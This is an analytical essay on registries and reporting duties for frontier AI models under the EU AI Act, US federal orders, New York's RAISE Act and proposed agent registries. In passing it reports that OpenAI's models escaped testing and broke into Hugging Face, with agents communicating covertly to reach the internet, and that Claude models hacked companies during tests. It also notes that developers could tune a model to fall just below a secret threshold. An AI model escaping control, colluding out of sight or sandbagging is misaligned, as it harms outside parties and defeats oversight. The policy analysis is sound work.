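Officials may contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

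Like a ship's flag, the EU representative required by Article 54 gives the authorities a responsible party within their reach, but it doesn't give the model a nationality or prevent other states from applying their own law. Article 54 does little for someone the model has harmed, since it doesn't make the representative liable for damage or require anyone to publish the representative's name. A victim can look up the EU representative for a foreign company's exam-scoring software in the public database, but Article 54 creates no similar record for frontier models.

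### The database of high-risk systems

The second record covers AI systems, the finished products, and classifies them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring, remote biometric identification, and tools that sort CVs or score exams as examples of high-risk uses. Article 49 of the *EU AI Act* requires the provider of such a system to register itself and the system before putting the system on the market. Providers must also register if they conclude that a system in one of the sensitive areas isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

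The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the database's fields. Article 49 shortens the list for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. *Annex II* from Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, marks the fields that don't apply in those areas.

| Information | High-risk system | High-risk system for police, migration or border control | System the provider considers not high-risk |
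|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, person filing and EU representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and a reference that makes the system traceable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and basic operating logic | Yes | No | No |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if there is one | Yes | No | No |
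| EU countries where the system is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Legal ground for treating the system as not high-risk | No | No | Yes |

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register too. They give their contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. A person whose application for benefits went through such a system could therefore find out which authority uses it, who made it and what risks the authority considered.

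Article 71 requires the Commission to make the database public, easy to search and machine-readable. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. Authorities using those systems also don't have to file the summaries of their assessments. There is a reasonable case for keeping secret how the police identify suspects. But an asylum seeker may have more at stake than a job applicant, and can't even look up whether a system exists. Providers of systems used in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, register them nationally instead of in the EU database.

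The database has no field for the general-purpose model a product contains. If the AI Office finds a serious flaw in a model, it can't search the database for the recruitment and credit products built on it, unless their providers happen to mention the model when they describe how the systems work. In China, the phones' regulatory records at least list Apple's filing number beside those of Alibaba's models. Adding a field for the underlying model, with the same identifier as the Article 52 list, would connect the EU's two records with very little effort.

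### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), of which the Future of Life Institute publishes a copy. Compliance & Risks, a regulatory information company, explains that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to abolish registration for systems whose providers consider them not high-risk. The final law kept this requirement, and a recital describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To reduce costs, however, the law removed two fields from the registration, a short summary of the provider's reasons for considering the system not high-risk and a list of the EU countries where the system was available. Both appear in the earlier version, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII*.

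The loss of the reasons matters more. A provider must still say which legal exemption it relies on, but a rejected job applicant can no longer read why the provider thinks that exemption applies. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. (The amendment also left a loose end, because Article 49 still lists one of the deleted fields among those required in the secure section.)

The Omnibus leaves the start date for registration unclear. For the uses that require registration, it postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but it doesn't mention the fifth section, which contains the registration duty. Taken literally, this means registration began on 2 August 2026. But the first section defines which systems are high-risk, and a provider can hardly have to register a high-risk system before that definition applies. Secure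 Privacy, a compliance software company, treated registration as also moving to December 2027, which seems the sensible reading.

Even then, the database may fill slowly. A system already on the market before that date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the exemption also covers further units of the same type. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company that wants to avoid registering a CV-sorting tool therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027 and change it as little as possible.

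### Confidentiality

Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the conduct of investigations. They may ask companies only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These limits would reduce the damage from a breach, but they also make it harder for officials to build the long historical record that Hadfield wants from a registry.

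When police or migration authorities develop a high-risk system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, and inspectors with security clearance go there to read it. The Act has no such arrangement for AI companies, although details of a frontier model's weaknesses could be just as sensitive.

Other governments have no general right to read the notifications. The Commission and EU member states may share confidential information with a foreign regulator under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Within the EU, the Omnibus clarified that bodies protecting fundamental rights can get documents through the national regulator when they need them for their work. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model receive separate information on its abilities and limits from its provider.

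### Models that never reach the market

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that the case raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

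Much of the AI Act's text suggests that a company with no plans to release a model has no duty to notify anyone about it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the Act. 张颖 adds that a "provider" of a model is by definition a company that places it on the market. Article 2(8) doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a break-in at another company hardly fits that description.

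There are also good arguments that the Act applies before a model is released. Article 52 requires notice as soon as it becomes known that a model will meet the condition, which would be odd if the Act applied only after release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the duties apply throughout a model's life cycle, which the Commission takes to include pre-training. Virkkunen made the same point in defence of the Act in October. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so that statement may not defeat the exclusion for research.

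*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways to bring internal use within the Act's provisions on scope, along with the objections to them. One provision covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. It might apply to an unreleased model running as a coding assistant in a developer's Dublin office, but the case would be harder to make for the same assistant in San Francisco. Because the provision applies to systems and Article 52 concerns models, even a successful argument that the provision covers internal use might not lead to a notification.

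The broad reading seems strongest for a model that its developer intends to sell, since the early deadline in Article 52 would otherwise achieve very little. It also has some support when a company has already released a version of the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines, an internal version from the same pre-training run counts as the same model, so it could have the same legal status as the public one. The answer for the Hugging Face break-in may therefore depend on whether OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as one of its products. A model trained separately and kept for research is the most likely to fall outside the duty, and it could be its developer's most capable model.

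Officials learned of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents before the public did. The Commission told reporters that both companies had informed it voluntarily, after their models had broken into other companies' systems.

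## United States federal reporting on frontier models

In 2024 the United States came close to requiring developers to give advance notice of large training runs, even for models they never release. The EU's AI Act may not require this. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another, under which developers may choose to give the government early access to new models. Both orders were meant to inform one government, mainly for national security, and neither creates a record the public can read.

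### The rule proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a compulsory survey of developers in January 2024. That September, in the Federal Register (2024), it proposed making the reports a permanent duty. Two activities would have to be reported:

- any training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, if its machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

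BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the order covered from 10^23 operations.

The cluster threshold is about twice the peak speed of the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Two data centres joined by a slower link would count as two clusters, so a company could train one model across both without either being large enough to report. Even so, registering clusters has an advantage over registering models because a cluster is in one place and is hard to copy. The order required owners to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Officials could use that list to ask every owner what it had been training, which is the closest equivalent in these cases to the radar that tracks unregistered satellites.

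The reporting duty covered American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. An American company training a model in Norway would have to report it, but a French company training in France would not, even if all its customers were American.

Reporting would follow a fixed timetable:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company emails BIS a notice of its reportable activities, including any planned for the next six months.
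2. BIS sends it detailed questions.
3. The company answers within 30 days.
4. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company resubmits them within 14 days. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
5. A company with nothing new to report confirms this every quarter, and can stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The confirmations would help BIS tell a company with nothing to report from one that had forgotten to file.

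A company that already planned a September training run would have to report it by 15 April. But a company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May would not have to report it until 15 July. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at half its peak speed, completes 10^26 operations in 23 days. BIS might therefore not learn of the run until about seven weeks after it ended.

The questions from BIS had to cover at least these subjects:

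- training under way or planned, and how the company protects it from physical and cyber attack;
- who owns the model's weights, who possesses them, and how they are protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and what the company did about them;
- other information about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

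BIS wanted red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Its separate questions about who owns and who possesses a model's weights make sense when a cloud company holds them for the developer. BIS did not ask for a permanent identifier for each model, although it could have added one.

### A defence law as the legal basis

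No statute dealt specifically with AI reporting, so the government relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. That law lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its questions on this basis, arguing that arms manufacturers would need powerful models, that those models had to be reliable and secure, and that the country had to prepare for adversaries using similar ones.

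The act only loosely supports some of these questions. It defines national defence mainly through military and energy production, critical infrastructure, stockpiling and space. A company's test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen is less closely connected to industrial capacity than a count of its chips. BIS could have argued that the result affects the protective equipment that industry must be able to produce, but a hostile court might not have accepted that argument for every question.

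Section 705 of the act also prohibits publishing or disclosing confidential business information collected this way, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The rule provided no public search page, so a buyer could not have checked whether a developer had filed.

BIS asked for comments by 11 October 2024, particularly on the thresholds, how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive", and the quarterly schedule, which McKernon and colleagues thought too frequent. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which a company able to afford such a training run could easily manage.

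BIS defined training to include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it set the thresholds per "training run" and did not clearly say whether successive runs on the same model should be added together. A developer that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if the two were added together.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026), before BIS had finalised the rule. In February 2026 an online tracker still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports without new legislation,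 as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

### The order of June 2026

The administration became more interested in seeing models early after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. By May, several large companies had agreed to share models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made narrower voluntary arrangements under President Biden.

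President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework in which a developer can:

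- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If the partners use the model for two months before the public launch, the government could have access three months before the public does. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it.

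A developer can refuse to provide access but cannot refuse the classification, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not know that its model is covered. In practice, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, and the order doesn't require anyone to tell the government that such a model exists.

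Being covered has no direct legal effect. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a site on national security law, adds that the administration could lawfully have imposed such a system only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the order cites no such statute.

Events that summer made the scheme look less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI got the "green light" for a wider launch on 8 July. The centre, a think tank critical of the administration, calls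 this de facto licensing.

OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government delayed a release, but it doesn't show that the government could have forced the company to wait. OpenAI might have refused without consequences, but after what had just happened to Anthropic, it had an obvious reason not to try. China's filing procedure also became a permit in practice, although companies there at least know they have to file and can look up who has filed.

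### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It did not publish the text. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

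Officials have revealed little about who takes part. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name the participating companies. Politico's sources described a narrower programme, limited to the leading American products. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which relays Politico's report, defends the secrecy. It argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, and that a government would want to keep what it learns private anyway.

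There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. These risks are a poor reason to hide the rules for taking part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has seen the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess what they are.

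The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes involving federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, while officials keep the final decision. It also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because none are public. Neither change would require revealing test questions.

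Another source of public information may have closed. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that the government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

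The administration's latest steps concern a separate agreement, a one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signers agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The published commitments do not include a list of models.

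### Fixed numbers and classified tests

| | Proposed rule of 2024 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Training runs and clusters above published thresholds | Models above a classified level of cyber capability |
| Who decides | The developer, by calculation | The NSA director |
| What the government gets | Written answers about training, weights, security and tests | Access to the model |
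| When | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| What protects the developer's information | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Terms set in the unpublished framework |

Testing capability directly can identify a small model that learned to hack from a larger one, which a compute threshold would miss. Officials with access can also run their own tests, whereas under the 2024 rule they would have had to rely on the developer's account. But the 2026 classification covers only cyber capability, while BIS would have asked about both hacking and pathogen design. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking could therefore escape the classification.

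The published thresholds were better for finding out which models exist. Under the 2024 rule, a developer could tell whether it had to report, and outsiders such as Epoch AI could estimate which models the government should know about. If a company had failed to file, an employee would have known that it was breaking the law. With a classified threshold, outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA's list is complete or whether the agency treats competitors alike.

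Customers can't consult the list either. Lisa Falzone, president of a security company, suggests in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) that sellers could use a federal review to win buyers' trust. Buyers have no official record to confirm that a model was reviewed, and a review wouldn't mean that the model had passed anything. The government could fix the first problem by publishing the names of covered models and their review dates once the models are on sale, while keeping the tests and results secret. Adversaries would learn which products the NSA considers good at hacking, but developers have often already announced that ability.

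## New York's registry of large frontier developers

New York will soon publish a list of the companies that build the largest AI models, something the federal government does not do. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 as part of the RAISE Act, provides for the list. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, is responsible for the registry. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November.

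### Which companies must file

The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to use that much. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company may therefore have to register before it has a finished model, and it can't avoid registering by moving its training into a subsidiary with no sales.

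A company with ample funding but little revenue can avoid registering. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells almost nothing. It would not have to file, although its model may be among the most capable in the world. It would still have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents, because those duties apply to every frontier developer. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to which companies a government needs to know about, although it is a sensible way to judge who can afford the paperwork.

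Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. A company based in Paris or Beijing needs a statement if it offers its model to customers in Manhattan. The act exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and the Empire AI research consortium.

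The rule covers developing and operating a model as well as releasing one, so it can apply to models that never reach the market. But the act covers only models with some connection to New York. If a California company kept a research model on servers in Texas and only its San Francisco staff used it, the act probably wouldn't apply. It might well apply if an engineer used the model from a New York office. Most leading developers sell something in New York and will have to register anyway, so this gap affects the list of companies less than the risk reports they must send about each model.

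A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model transfers or anything the developer reported changes materially. A funding round that gives a new investor 6% of a private developer would presumably require early renewal.

Section 1428 makes registration a condition of doing business, but it doesn't let DIGIT reject a complete statement or cancel one because a model seems dangerous.

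### The required fields

| What the statement must give | What an official can do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer's identity and every name it does business under | Connect a brand to a company |
| Address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York | Find the company |
| If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held: everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who did in the past five years | See who has a large stake, and who recently had one |
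| If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded: everyone who beneficially owns 50% or more of the developer | Identify a parent company or majority owner |
| Names and contact details of a first, second and third contact | Get an answer when the usual person is away |

This information tells the state which company to contact and hold accountable, and who owns it. Officials could see that a foreign government's investment fund holds 8% of a private developer, or that two apparently separate developers share an owner. The five-year history makes it harder to hide an owner by transferring shares just before filing.

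The 50% test for public companies is much weaker, since few listed companies have a shareholder that large. American securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a listed company report their stakes, so officials can often find the names in those reports. The test can also miss the person who controls a company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta but far less than half of its shares, so he might not appear in Meta's statement if DIGIT takes "interest" to mean a share of the equity.

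The required fields do not include a model's name, training compute, release date, version or identifier. A developer that sells a model to another company must renew its statement, but the renewed statement need not identify the model. To find out which models a registered company has, an official must look at the transparency reports on the company's website, which describe only the models it has released.

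DIGIT could fix this without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider further reporting or publication requirements. A list of each company's frontier models, with a permanent identifier and approximate training compute for each, would make the registry far more useful for identification. Developers already have to work out the compute to know whether the act covers them. DIGIT would have to keep unreleased models in a confidential part of the list, but it already has to receive other information in confidence.

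### What the portal asks for

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes three steps for registration. A large developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the filer is authorized to act for it, and submits the information the disclosure statement requires. The guide mentions no fields beyond those in the statute.

Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The department's guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each calendar quarter, unless the office agrees to another reasonable schedule. The first full quarter under the act ends on 31 March 2027, so the first regular deadline is 30 April. Officials could learn things about unreleased models from these summaries that the registration fields don't cover, although the act doesn't say what a summary must contain.

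### The cost of not registering

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. It can also collect any assessment the company owes. A full year without filing would cost:

$1,000 × 365 = $365,000

That is about 0.073% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to register, one with revenue just above $500 million. Larger developers would hardly notice the fine, and a company that badly wanted to hide an investor might be willing to pay it.

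Under New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can also sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The grounds include failing to "publish or transmit a compliant document" required by the act. This seems to cover disclosure statements, and the fines under section 1428 are in addition to any other penalty. A developer could reply that the legislature set a specific, smaller penalty for this failure and meant courts to use it instead. Even a $1 million penalty would be only 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold.

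A court order to stop serving New York could cost a developer more in a day than DIGIT's fines would in a year. Section 1428 forbids an unregistered company to operate, and New York's Executive Law separately lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law. Nobody has yet tested this approach against an AI developer, and a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

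The state is preparing to enforce the act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November and chose Cristy Phillips to lead it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The unit was still hiring at the time. Its lawyers will have to deal with loose drafting, because the $1,000 fine applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. That wording could be read to include a cloud company that runs someone else's model, but the fine probably doesn't apply to such a company, because the rule that creates the duty mentions only large frontier developers.

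### What an injured person can get from it

The act doesn't give anyone a private right to sue over a violation. If a developer fails to register and its model then causes a loss, the victim can't claim damages for the missing statement. But the act preserves existing rights and remedies, so the victim can still sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence or a defective product. The developer can still argue that someone else was responsible.

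For such a claim, the registry supplies the developer's legal name and perhaps its address and owners. Knowing the owners is of limited use because shareholders normally don't have to pay a company's debts, but it may lead a claimant to a parent company that took part in the decisions that caused the harm.

The statement doesn't show whether the developer has liability insurance or who was running the model when it caused harm, which may have been a customer. It also doesn't list an agent to accept the papers that begin a lawsuit, because its contacts are for inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. The lack of an agent matters little for an American company authorised to do business in New York, since state law already makes the secretary of state its agent for this purpose. But a foreign developer that only sells online may have no agent in New York, and serving papers on it abroad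 can take months.

### Who may read the records

DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without the details of their contacts. The statute doesn't specify what else the list must show. Excluding the contacts would hardly be necessary if the list held only company names, so DIGIT can probably publish addresses and owners too, but it could also publish very little.

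The public may also be able to obtain disclosure statements through New York's freedom of information law. The act exempts incident reports and reports on internal risk from that law, but section 1428 contains no such exemption for disclosure statements. If a journalist requested one, the office could withhold it only under the law's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal privacy.

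The internal risk summaries are more tightly protected, and DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to limit them to authorised staff. The office may choose to share these summaries and the incident reports with other government bodies after considering factors such as an incident's severity and the need to coordinate. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Each state would then not need to demand the same reports, but every additional recipient would add a possible source of leaks.

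From 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and leading legislators a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. The act doesn't require DIGIT to publish this report. A buyer will therefore be able to see that a developer has registered, but not whether it has reported an incident.

Many alarming events may never enter these records, because the act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Outside a test designed to provoke it, deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Narayan describes how OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Nobody was hurt, so the act would require OpenAI to report a similar break-in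 only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception, or if the harm came from a risk large enough to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

### California, Illinois and the AI LEAD Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as New York's act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 has no equivalent of section 1428 of New York's act, so California officials don't automatically receive a list of a developer's owners. MultiState adds that California doesn't charge developers for the cost of supervision. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

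Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and adds independent audits of whether developers comply. An audit could reveal that a company ignores its own safety framework, which a registry's ownership fields would not show. New York's legislators also considered requiring outside audits, but MultiState reports that they dropped the requirement from the bill.

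The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, deals more directly with the problem of suing foreign developers. It would let people bring product liability claims over harm from AI systems, and would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to accept legal papers before offering its system there. It also appears to provide for a public register of those agents. To be useful to a claimant, each entry would need at least the developer's legal name and the agent's name and American address. Product names would also help, since a victim may know only the chatbot's name. The bill lapses if it hasn't become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

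## Registries of AI agents

New York's list will name the company that trained a model, but someone with a claim over an AI agent's actions may need to find the agent's user. A shopkeeper might order stock through an agent that runs one company's model inside another company's software. If the bill goes unpaid, the supplier has a claim against the shopkeeper and probably none against the model's developer. Several authors therefore want registries with an entry for each agent.

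Tracing an agent is sometimes easy. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, observes that OpenAI would have been an obvious defendant for Hugging Face. But a supplier may know only an account name and a payment method that no longer works, and the agent may have stopped running before the bill was due. Srinivasan (2026) draws on failures in automated trading and similar systems to argue that agents must be traceable before something goes wrong, because investigators struggle to reconstruct what interacting agents did.

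### The comparison with companies

Hadfield notes that the agents available in mid-2025 caused little trouble of this kind, because users had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase. Developers want agents that work for days without such help. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has proposed testing whether an agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might hire people, order goods and rent warehouse space from businesses that don't know its user.

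Companies once posed a similar problem, since a company has no body and its shareholders may live anywhere. Each company must now register someone to accept legal papers, so a creditor can sue without tracking down the shareholders. Hadfield wants AI agents to have identification that is just as public and durable.

The comparison with companies weakens once a case has begun. A company can own property and be the defendant, but an agent currently can't, so its entry must lead to someone who can. Hadfield leaves legislatures to choose between the user and the developer, but if they make either one strictly liable (responsible without proof of fault), the law must also require a public link between the agent and that party. Private registries could handle disputes between their own members but couldn't do much for outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

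The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a registry at the Federal Trade Commission. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mark Warner (2026), describes the registry as being "for trusted AI agents", but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would register the companies that provide agents to consumers. Providers would have to register before their agents could use large online platforms, and the commission could remove any provider that broke the rules. The bill doesn't settle when an agent's order binds its user, or who bears the loss from an unauthorised order. A seller could use the registry to find the agent's provider, but would then have to ask the provider for the customer's name.

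### What the designs put in an entry

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each "instance", meaning one running agent with its own user, memory and tools. The identifier could link to certificates describing which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive data. A separate process, "identity binding", verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. This link could serve as evidence that the agent made a contract for that person or company (its "principal"), but it needn't be public. Existing technology meets only part of this need. A login token works with one service, so it can't connect an agent's activity across several, and IP addresses change and are often shared.

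The design from an August 2026 workshop concentrates on keeping the principal's name private. The Center for AI Safety and Hadfield brought together 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and regulators, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the result. A registry run by a third party checks who the principal is and gives the agent a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different code, so two shops can't combine their records of the same customer. The registry also holds a profile with:

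- a "bill of materials" listing the agent's models, their evaluations and its provider;
- the principal;
- what the agent may do, and who authorised it;
- other details that a particular industry needs, such as the agent's purpose.

A counterparty can ignore an agent's entry, check only that its identifier exists, or ask for parts of its profile. A neutral party can hold the sensitive fields in escrow and release them through legal process if the agent causes harm. The scheme needs no new law, so an entry helps trace the principal without changing anyone's liability.

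*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes state registries of AI agents under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The public record shows that an agent is registered, that an identified person stands behind it, and whether it has been revoked, which ends its authority to act. The record contains no names, prices or contract terms. The registrar knows the person's identity, discloses it as national law provides, and uses it to refuse new registrations from people whose earlier agents it has revoked. The agent shows a counterparty its principal, the limits of its authority and the governing law, and the counterparty checks these against sealed records in the registry.

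Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would give registration more legal effect, in three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier | Makes the agent visible to the legal system |
| Standard | A set of defined attributes | Creates a new kind of legal object and gives legal protections |
| Full | A surety bond, which pays valid claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read | Provides money and a procedure for claims |

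Standard registration is constitutive, like registration of land in Croatia. Werbach uses limited liability to persuade people to register voluntarily, though courts could still "pierce the veil" and reach the people behind an agent. This is a good incentive for users, but it might leave suppliers worse off. If the standard tier provides limited liability and only the full tier requires a bond, a supplier could deal with a properly registered agent that has no money and whose user is protected by limited liability, so a careful supplier would insist on full registration.

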